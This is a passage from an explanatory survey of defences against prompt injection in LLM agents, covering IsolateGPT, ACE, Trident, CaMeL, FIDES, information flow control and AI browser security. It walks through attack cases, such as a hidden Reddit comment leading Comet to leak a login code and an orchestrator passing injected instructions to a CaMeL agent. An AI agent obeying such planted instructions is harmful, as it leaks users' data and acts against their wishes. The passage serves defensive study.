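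The spokes had stayed isolated from one another, but some model has to read both fares to compare them, and that model receives anything Quick Ride returns. Li and colleagues found two more attacks on the hub.

| Attack | What Quick Ride's developer does | What IsolateGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Execution manager hijack | Returns an instruction to raise the rival's fare | Reported the inflated fare |
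| Execution flow disruption | Returns a claim that all fare apps are compromised and used for crime | Stopped before calling Metro Hail and reported a technical problem |
| Planner manipulation | Writes in the app's description that the planner should exclude Metro Hail | Showed only Quick Ride's fare |

They demonstrated each attack with one example and gave no success rates, so the attacks may not work every time. The planner manipulation attack also violates Wu and colleagues' stated assumption that someone reviews app descriptions before users can install the apps. That assumption is hard to rely on, since OpenAI's reviewer accepted Expedia's claim to every travel query. The other two attacks are more damaging to IsolateGPT because they spread from a malicious app to the rest of the system, which Wu and colleagues had set out to prevent.

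Li and colleagues distinguish two threat models. In the weak one, the system can trust an app's description and its input and output schema, but not what the app returns. In the strong one, everything from the developer may be malicious. According to their analysis, IsolateGPT protects its planning only under the weak threat model. Under both threat models, its protection of private data depends on how well the user answers the prompts.

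### ACE: planning before reading

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases. In the abstract phase, a model reads only the user's request and doesn't see even the names of the installed apps. It invents the functions the task needs and writes a short program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python. To summarise a document, it might invent one function that loads a document and another that summarises text, then write a program that passes the result of the first to the second. App developers can't have influenced the program, because the model hasn't read any of their text.

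In the concrete phase, ACE looks for installed apps that can perform the invented functions. A similarity search narrows the choice, then another model compares each remaining app with the function and writes code to translate between their formats. The model makes each comparison without seeing the other apps' descriptions, so an instruction in Quick Ride's description to exclude Metro Hail has no effect. If several apps would work, ACE prefers a plan that needs fewer privileges. For example, it would choose an app that only reads files over one that also uses the network. It also checks labels on the data and rejects a plan that would send bank details to an app with no clearance for financial information.

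The execution phase runs the program as written. Each app has its own container, a closed environment with only the privileges that the app needs. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code, carries data between the containers and checks that each result has the right type. ACE never puts an app's output in a planning model's context window. If Quick Ride returns a paragraph of instructions where the program requires a number, the type check fails. Where the program requires text, it treats the instructions as text to display or pass on.

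ACE doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. The matching model still reads the app's description, so Quick Ride could exaggerate what it does to get into the plan. A summarising app with its own language model could also be misled by a document and return a false summary, but neither app could add a step to the program.

### Perfect security on a narrow test

ACE blocked the three attacks on IsolateGPT and all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, whichever models Li and colleagues used. This is to be expected, because ACE's defence doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. A test case counts as a failure only if the system calls one of the attacker's apps, and ACE cannot call an app that isn't in its plan.

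But ACE often failed to do what the user had asked. It completed 75.2% of the tasks with the best pair of models, GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching, and 47.2% with GPT-4o in both roles. Li and colleagues don't report how an unprotected system would have done on the same tasks, so it's unclear exactly how much the protection reduced task completion.

Some of the failures came from planning without seeing the apps. One user asked ACE to "find my future flight", meaning a flight already booked. The planner invented a function that searches for flights by origin, destination and date. The user's Expedia app could look up existing reservations, but the matching model treated this as a different function, and the plan failed. An ordinary assistant would have had the Expedia app's description and interpreted the request correctly. In another case, ACE found the right Dropbox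 app, but the translation code looked for the file's size in the wrong place and crashed.

InjecAgent is also an easy test for a system that plans in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each InjecAgent task takes a single step. *Trident* (2026) adds that no task can depend on what a tool returns, so a system can pass without changing its plan.

### When the instructions are in the email

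Many real tasks depend on what the agent finds. In an example from *Trident*, a manager forwards an employee a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests about a recent event. The employee tells the agent to do whatever the email asks and to pay from the team's account. If the agent makes its plan before reading the email, nothing an attacker has hidden in the email can affect the plan, but the plan can't include the caterer's requests either.

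This is a general limit of planning first. If outside text can't change the plan, hostile text can't redirect the agent, but neither can helpful text, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that discovers partway through a task that an online service has changed, and has to read the new documentation and switch to a different address.

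*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a named file specifies the action, but the amount and payee come from the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the action open. The study found that defences generally became less effective as requests left more open. ACE's kind of plan suits the first request and can handle the second by reading the file and then paying. But the plan only determines the steps, so someone who can alter the bill can still change the account number. ACE's privacy labels track how secret data is, not whether a stranger wrote it.

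*AgentDyn* measures how much a fixed plan limits an agent, using 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that all require the agent to change its plan partway through. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without any defence. It completed none with CaMeL, a defence that also writes its program before reading outside data. Tool Filter, a simpler defence inspired by IsolateGPT, picks the tools for a task at the start and blocks the rest. It cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 4.2%, but also cut completed tasks to 8.3%, because it had usually blocked a tool the agent needed later. *AgentDyn* did not test ACE, which fixes its plans in the same way.

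A score of zero is unsurprising, since the tasks were chosen to be impossible for a fixed plan. Its importance depends on how common such tasks are. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark of office and banking tasks, *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of 97 that need replanning, while *Trident* counts 20 whose plan depends on outside data. People who want an agent to clear their inbox will run into such tasks much more often.

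### Letting a little information through

*Trident* presents a system that lets outside text affect the plan only in small, measured amounts. The planning model never reads the caterer's email; a second model reads it, but has no tools and can only fill in a form, for instance with a yes or no for whether the email contains an invoice. A third model writes the security rules from the user's request and the administrator's policy, without access to the email or the planner's proposals. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything the models produce.

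The monitor counts how much the planner learns, in bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, because it has two possible values. If the answers use at most β bits, and signals such as a refused tool call use at most σ, then an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

different courses of action, provided that everything else stays the same. With three bits, that would be eight. In tests, however, the typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million possibilities, so the limit is of little practical comfort. The paper acknowledges that the budgets never came into play in its main experiments, and credits the results to hiding the raw text, the rules and the user's approval.

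Protection depends more on the rules in the caterer example. Suppose an attacker adds a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The monitor allows payments only to accounts in the company's own vendor list, so it would block a payment to the new account. The company has no independent record of the amount, so the monitor can only enforce a cap, in this case $5,000.

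On 45 new tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to outside content, the system completed 54% to 74% while under attack, depending on the model. CaMeL completed less than 10% with the two models tested. The system asked the user for approval about once per task. When the test program approved every request, between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded, and an attack designed for this system succeeded 10% of the time. None succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. On AgentDojo, the system cost roughly 3 to 16 times as much as an undefended agent.

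*Trident* recovers much of the usefulness that a fixed plan gives up but, like IsolateGPT, depends on the user reading the prompts. *Trident* acknowledges that no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wants when the request is as open as "Do what Jane's email says".

ACE handles one request at a time, whereas *SPA* (2026) applies a similar design to an agent that keeps data between requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, which controls a browser agent's network requests, because any click that changes something on a website must eventually send one. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) review work on isolation and find that researchers have good tests for attacks from users and outside content, but have studied isolation between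 cooperating agents less systematically. They also point out that most benchmarks test one boundary at a time, although real attacks often cross several.

### What products isolate

Developers can install IsolateGPT as an add-on for the LlamaIndex toolkit. Commercial products mostly isolate the agent from the computer it works on, rather than apps from one another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files and restricted network access. Claude Code lets users choose how many of its actions need their approval. Jing and colleagues also cite Anthropic's managed agents, which separate the model from the environment where its actions run.

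There is no common standard for isolation yet. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found approaches ranging from no sandbox to holding changes only in memory. One agent used a second language model to judge whether an action was safe.

A cloud sandbox can stop a coding agent from deleting files on its user's laptop, and it keeps one task from contaminating another, but it doesn't separate the tools within a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate attempt to separate tools in any of the agents it examined. Their tools wrote results into one shared context, where one tool's output could influence the next, as in the attack that redirected a ChatGPT user's hotel search to Osaka.

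## CaMeL: controlling information flow

An agent that fixes its plan before reading anything can still pay the wrong account, because the account number comes from a bill that somebody else wrote. Information flow control (IFC) tracks such values by attaching a label to each piece of data, copying the label to anything computed from that data, and checking the label before the data leaves the system or triggers an action.

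Information flow control dates from the 1970s. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL, a system that applies it to agents.

### Labels that travel with the data

A permission system controls who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. An employee with access to the salary database can paste salaries into a public document. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed giving every file, variable and user a security class, with rules for which classes each class of information may flow into. When a program computes something from several inputs, the result gets a class that covers all of them. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Anything derived from both medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

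The classes form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a single lowest class above them both. The label for a combination is therefore always clear.

Systems for agents often use two labels. S(x) is the set of sources that could have influenced x, and R(x) is the set of people permitted to read it. If a program computes z from x and y, then

S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

When a result combines two inputs, its sources are the union of the inputs' sources, because anyone who could alter either input could have altered the result. Its permitted readers are the intersection of the inputs' readers, because someone who may read only one input should not learn about the other from the result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one document open to users A, B and C and another open to B, C and D. Only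 B and C may read a text that combines them. If the same groups could edit the two documents, all four users could have influenced the combined text.

Before sending z to a set of recipients D, the software checks that D ⊆ R(z), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. Before a risky action, it can also check that S(z) contains only trusted sources.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought this kind of tracking to Android phones. The system followed several kinds of private data through the phone as apps ran. It found that 20 of 30 popular apps potentially misused private information, according to a later version of the paper. A processor-heavy test ran 32% slower with tracking on, but users of ordinary apps would hardly have noticed the slowdown.

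Tracking copies of data misses some leaks. Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 only if a secret number a is 0. Anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. Denning called this an implicit flow. Many practical systems, including TaintDroid, control only explicit flows, in which the program directly transfers the data.

### The dual-LLM pattern

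Labels are of limited use in an ordinary agent, because anything its model writes could depend on any text in the context window. Once the model has read one email from a stranger, the software has to treat everything the model writes afterward as untrusted to be safe.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller written in ordinary code passes data between them.

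If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user on the privileged model's instruction. The privileged model receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email can't reach it.

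Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use the quarantined model's answer to persuade users to paste their own data into a hostile website.

The CaMeL paper identified another weakness, which is that the quarantined model can supply values to tools even though it can't call them. If it reads an email address from a document that an attacker has edited, the privileged model may send a confidential file there without seeing the address.

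### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes a program in a restricted form of Python, based on the user's request and the tool descriptions. A custom interpreter runs the program, labels every variable and checks a policy before each tool call. ACE also writes its program first, but it checks labels on the plan before running it, whereas CaMeL checks the actual values during the run.

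The CaMeL paper's main example, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces, is a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are both in the meeting notes. Suppose that the user, Bob and an outside contractor can all read and edit the notes, while only the user and Bob may read the document. A simplified program would look like this:

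| Line | Sources of the result | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes = get_meeting_notes()` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob, contractor |
| `name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob, contractor |
| `address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob, contractor |
| `document = fetch_document(name)` | User, Bob, contractor | User, Bob |
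| `send_email(address, document)` | – | – |

The contractor has added a line to the notes that falsely gives the contractor's own address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns this address, and the third line stores it. The fourth line fetches the document. The interpreter then intersects the readers of the document with the readers of its name, leaving the user and Bob.

At the fifth line, the policy allows the email only if the recipient is permitted to read the attachment. The contractor's address is not on the list of permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the call without having to detect that the line in the notes was an attack. If the notes had contained Bob's real address, the email would have gone out.

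A stricter policy would also require the address to come from a trusted source. This would block the legitimate email too, because the contractor could have edited the notes. Willison describes a compromise in which the system sends email to known addresses automatically and asks the user to approve any others.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model has to be capable enough to write programs, but it is never given the notes or the document. The quarantined model could be a small one on the user's computer because its task is easier, so the company that runs the larger model would receive only the request.

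### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created the benchmark that most of this research uses. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains tasks for the user, such as paying a bill, and goals for an attacker, such as sending money to a different account. The researchers paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, so the number of security tests is

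40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629.

AgentDojo measures how many of its 97 tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code determines each result by checking the environment afterwards, because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

The CaMeL paper said that its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other groups support this for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the whole benchmark, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack, and the user's task in only 195 of the 629 attacked cases. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and 356, although it did not stop every attack. These figures may underestimate CaMeL, because they come from the developers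 of a competing system, who had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. A better model may write better programs, but it can't finish a task that the policy forbids.

CaMeL also costs more to run, because it uses more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A version based on CaMeL had a token overhead of 1.88 times compared with an undefended agent. One based on FIDES, Microsoft's system, had an overhead of 29.6 times, because it resent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

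### FIDES: planning one step at a time

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to keep more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can see trusted results from earlier steps. When part of a tool's result is less trusted than what is already in the context window, FIDES stores that part in a variable. For example, the planner might see an email's time, with a variable name in place of its body.

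A policy can set different rules for different parts of a tool call. For example, FIDES can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted text, while allowing the message to contain a summary of a web page.

For some tasks, the planner needs information about what a variable contains. Suppose the user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. The planner has a quarantined model check whether the emails contain a request and accepts only yes or no as the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. An attacker can cause a false yes but can't use it to deliver an instruction.

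Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, using GPT-4o for both. They left out of their count of successful attacks any cases they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
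| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent, meaning the basic agent with policy checks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. When both systems used o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16%. Many of the failures in banking were deliberate, because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

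The policy checks stopped every attack even in the basic agent, so variables mainly made the agent more useful. The security result depends on accurate labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attacks will use.

### Wrong data in a permitted action

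In the request about Bob, the contractor could have changed the name of the document instead of the address. If Bob is allowed to read the other document too, the policy permits the email. Nothing leaks, but the user sends Bob the wrong file, which the contractor chose.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. Most of them still leave the attacker some influence.

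| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the text of an email to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
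| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by name | Supply a false value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the text of an email to the user's boss |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the database query made from the prompt |

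CaMeL adds labels and policies to the fifth pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and choosing a pattern to suit each one. For example, a customer service bot that only points people to the right settings page can use an action selector, but that pattern would be useless for answering email.

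Agents that work through a screen are especially easy to mislead in this way, because the model that reads the screen decides where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested banner advertisements that imitated cookie notices. One extra check compared the screen image with the page's code. It caught simple banners, which the code identified as advertisements, but missed a more elaborate kind.

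### When one agent instructs another

Larger systems often have an orchestrator, an agent that gives parts of the job to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, the orchestrator had a quarantined model summarise the result, and a third agent sent the message. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents treated this instruction as untrusted data and followed their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the instruction and added a line to its program that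 emailed the data out.

The three agents ran without any policies. A rule about who may receive applicants' details could have stopped the email, but it would have needed the original labels, which the request did not include. The researchers' own version, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels.

On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The standard attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system, though the difference was modest with the strongest models.

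Garby and colleagues also found gaps within a single CaMeL agent. CaMeL changes a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs, so it can miss an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. Such a leak is harder for an attacker to arrange because it would have to come from a program that the privileged model wrote for an honest request.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to set a policy for every tool, such as a rule that an attachment may go only to its permitted readers. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's statement that users must write and maintain these policies, and doubts that they can. After two decades of work on application security, he had still not fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Generating policies automatically from a user's request remains an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

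A system can ask the user whenever no policy covers a case, but it then depends on careful answers, as IsolateGPT does.

### Label creep

Correct labels can also make an agent useless. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails about a trade fair, to send to colleagues Bob, Carol and Dan. Like FIDES, the system treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

| Email | Permitted readers | Permitted readers of the summary so far |
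|---|---|---|
| Stand booking | User, Bob, Carol, Dan | User, Bob, Carol, Dan |
| Budget | User, Bob, Carol | User, Bob, Carol |
| Dan's travel dates | User, Dan | User |

After the third email, only the user may read the summary, because Bob and Carol were not on the email about Dan's travel and Dan was not on the one about the budget. The restriction applies even to a sentence about the stand, because the software can't tell which emails influenced which sentence. If the agent keeps the emails in its context window, everything it writes afterwards has the same label.

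This problem is called label creep. CaMeL can delay it by summarising each email separately, so that all four readers are still allowed to see the summary of the stand booking. The problem returns as soon as the program combines the summaries.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how far a better arrangement of agents can limit label creep. Their simulations used no language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls needed the results of others. The researchers divided the calls among several agents and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received data from an agent with a sensitive label, carried a sensitive label until the end of the task.

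They measured the loss of usefulness as

L = (tool calls made with a sensitive label) / (all tool calls).

With five agents and four sensitive calls, L was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a central orchestrator than when agents could contact each other directly. An orchestrator picks up the label of everything it forwards and passes that label on to agents that don't need the sensitive data. Across nine arrangements of agents, L tended to be lower when more pairs had direct links, with a rank correlation of −0.96.

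Spreading the work over more agents also reduced L, because each agent saw less of the data. But more agents means more links to monitor. If every pair of n agents is linked, there are n(n−1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced L in every arrangement.

None of these measures stopped the labels from spreading, even when each agent communicated only with the agents whose results it needed. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation probably overstates the practical harm, since a policy may allow many calls with a sensitive label, and random networks of calls may not resemble real office work. The upward trend in labels is hard to dispute, however, because the simulation has no way to lower a label.

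### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification lets more people read a piece of data, as when the user looks at the trade fair summary and agrees to share it with all three colleagues. Endorsement treats data from an untrusted source as trusted, as when the user confirms that an address found in the meeting notes really is Bob's. Both are deliberate exceptions to the rules, so whoever or whatever decides on them becomes part of the trusted computing base.

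FIDES can make an exception based on the type of an answer. A policy may accept a yes or no from an untrusted email because it carries only one bit, but that bit can still matter a great deal if the question is whether to approve a payment. The version tested on AgentDojo did not enforce answer types, so the results above don't measure how well this works.

Garby and colleagues object that when such a value passes, nobody can tell from the run whether the exception was harmless or a leak. They designed a small programming language in which every endorsement is an explicit command that a reviewer can find. They also gave a computer-checked proof that endorsing data does not weaken the rules about who may read it. An agent written in this language completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

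*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) restricts each exception to one field of one tool call. Suppose a coding agent reads the name of a failed file from an error log that anyone can write to. A model may propose that file name, but ordinary code checks that it is a valid path within the project and releases it only for the field that holds the path. The same log can't supply the value for the field that records whether someone has approved the change. In 400 trials on coding tasks, the agent safely completed 231 and no unauthorised value got through. The check covers only whether the log may supply the value, so the agent can still edit the right file badly.

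Costa and colleagues mention the simpler option of marking a document as trusted once an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. If an attacker got an email past the classifier, as the EchoLeak researchers did with Microsoft's, the system would label the attacker's instructions as trusted.

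## AI browsers: the same-origin policy

CaMeL and FIDES label data by where it came from. Web browsers have long done something similar but simpler. They assign every page to an origin, and the same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading pages from another. In an AI browser, an agent reads and clicks on pages for the user. The browser still enforces the policy on scripts, but the agent itself can carry data from one site to another.

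### What the policy prevents

A web page's origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number in its address. Pages on https://www.example.com share an origin, but the browser treats a page as having a different origin if its address uses http instead or leaves out the "www".

Suppose a user is logged in to their email in one tab and opens an unfamiliar website in another. The email service recognises the user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. Without the same-origin policy, a script on any website the user visited could request the inbox through the browser and read their email. The policy prevents this because the script and the inbox have different origins. It also applies when one page shows another inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

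The user can still copy a sentence from an email and paste it into the other site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy restricts automatic transfers by scripts but not transfers that a person chooses to make.

### How an agent carries data across

Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with built-in agents. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds an agent to an ordinary browser. All three agents work with the user's logins.

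Lee (2026) describes a user who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the agent to email a summary of the article. The agent has to read one site and type into the other. The same-origin policy doesn't block this, because no script has read a page from another origin. But hostile instructions in a web page could lead the agent to copy an email into a public forum in the same way.

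Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. Four could read frames from other origins: Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Firefox gave its assistant only the text of the outer page, which is safer but rules out most of what people want an agent to do.

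The researchers got Atlas to copy text from one origin into a form on another. The other three browsers had the abilities this attack needs, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks of this kind succeed. In their test, the agent handles private information on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy, and then visits a page where an attacker has left instructions to disclose it. BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser tested with GPT-5.4, copied data from a staff portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but copied most kinds of data into Google Forms in every run. Atlas leaked data to Google Forms in all three runs for nine of the ten kinds of source site, though three runs are too few for a reliable rate. The pages were mostly imitations, but the leaks were not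 confined to one product.

BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. When the user asked it to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on that page, it always included private text from a frame belonging to another site. It did not leak the text when it visited the two sites one after the other.

### Comet and the Reddit comment

In the best-known case, the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet in August 2025. Brave was building a competing assistant, but its account is specific and includes a demonstration. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a user who opens a Reddit thread and asks Comet to summarise it. One of the comments contains hidden instructions, which Comet follows. It finds the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's Gmail and posts the address and code in a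 reply on Reddit. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account, even though the user only asked for a summary.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Later tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. According to SQ Magazine, Perplexity told the news site CNET that it had patched the flaw.

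That October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that attackers could also inject prompts into Comet through text hidden in a screenshot, and described a related flaw in Fellou, another AI browser. Willison responded that he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category.

### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

In July 2026 the security company Manifold published a flaw in Claude for Chrome that an attacker can exploit without misleading the model. The extension has nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the extension never checks whether the click is real. Another extension can forge one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

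The attack requires the user to have installed a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. An extension that already has permission to read Gmail would gain little from the attack, but one with access only to claude.ai would be able to read email without the user's permission, which makes this another confused deputy attack.

An earlier repair did not remove the flaw. In the spring, researchers had found that other extensions could send Claude any instruction, a vulnerability they called ClaudeBleed. One of them, Gispan, said in a report carried by longform.social that Anthropic's extension trusted the origin claude.ai without checking which script there was sending the message. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to the fixed tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the same callers could still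 request those tasks.

According to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026), Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Manifold also reported that the extension applied a setting in a web address regardless of who wrote the address. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both. TechRadar reports that Anthropic classed the second finding as informational because only its own systems were supposed to write that setting. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged eight releases later.

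By default, Claude asks the user to approve the forged task (The Hacker News, 2026). Users who have turned on "Act without asking" get no warning, and Manifold raised its severity rating for them from high to critical.

### Chrome's limits on where an agent can go

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published in December, describes Google's design for agents in Chrome. An agent has to work across sites, for instance to add a recipe's ingredients to a shopping cart, so Chrome doesn't confine it to one origin. Instead, a gating function selects the origins relevant to the task and sorts them into two sets. The agent may only read pages from the first set, such as the recipe site, but may read, click and type on pages from the second, such as the shop. Chrome hides frames that belong to any other origin from the agent, including most advertisements.

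A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before it happens. It receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action but not the raw text of web pages, so an attacker can't use a page to give it instructions directly. If the agent proposed opening Gmail while summarising a Reddit thread, the critic should block the action. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, buys something or sends a message.

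This design would probably have stopped the attack on Comet, but the first release kept only the set of origins where the agent could both read and act, so it could not yet treat the recipe site as read-only. Models also still decide which sites and actions are relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that Google had not explained how the gating function judges relevance or how well it resists manipulation. If a task needs both Gmail and Reddit, the list of origins can't prevent the agent from copying a private email into a comment. The critic might notice, but Parker publishes no success rates for it and calls prompt injection an "open challenge".

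Google Cloud later described the same combination of critic and origin limits for Chrome's auto browse feature.

### The gap between clicks and their meaning

A list of permitted sites doesn't control what the agent does on them. Most agents have tools with names like "send email", which a policy can allow or forbid, but a browser agent has tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. A click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page, so a rule about clicks can't distinguish between the two.

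Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, call this the semantic gap. In their example, an agent that was forbidden to navigate directly to Hacker News searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. Their solution is to check the requests that the browser sends to websites. No matter how the agent reaches the button to place an order, pressing it sends the shop's server an order request, which a program can recognise.

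ceLLMate requires a website to publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches each kind of request to a plain name such as "PlaceOrder". The site's developers or another trusted party then write policies that allow an action, forbid it or attach a condition, such as a maximum price. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the policies the task needs. It reads only the user's request and the list of policies, so a hostile web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and until the user changes it, ceLLMate blocks everything else.

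Suppose the user asks the agent to comment "we are working on it" on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems with it.

| What the agent tries to do | Does the task need it? | Can a check on requests stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 745 | Yes | – |
| Post a comment there | Yes | – |
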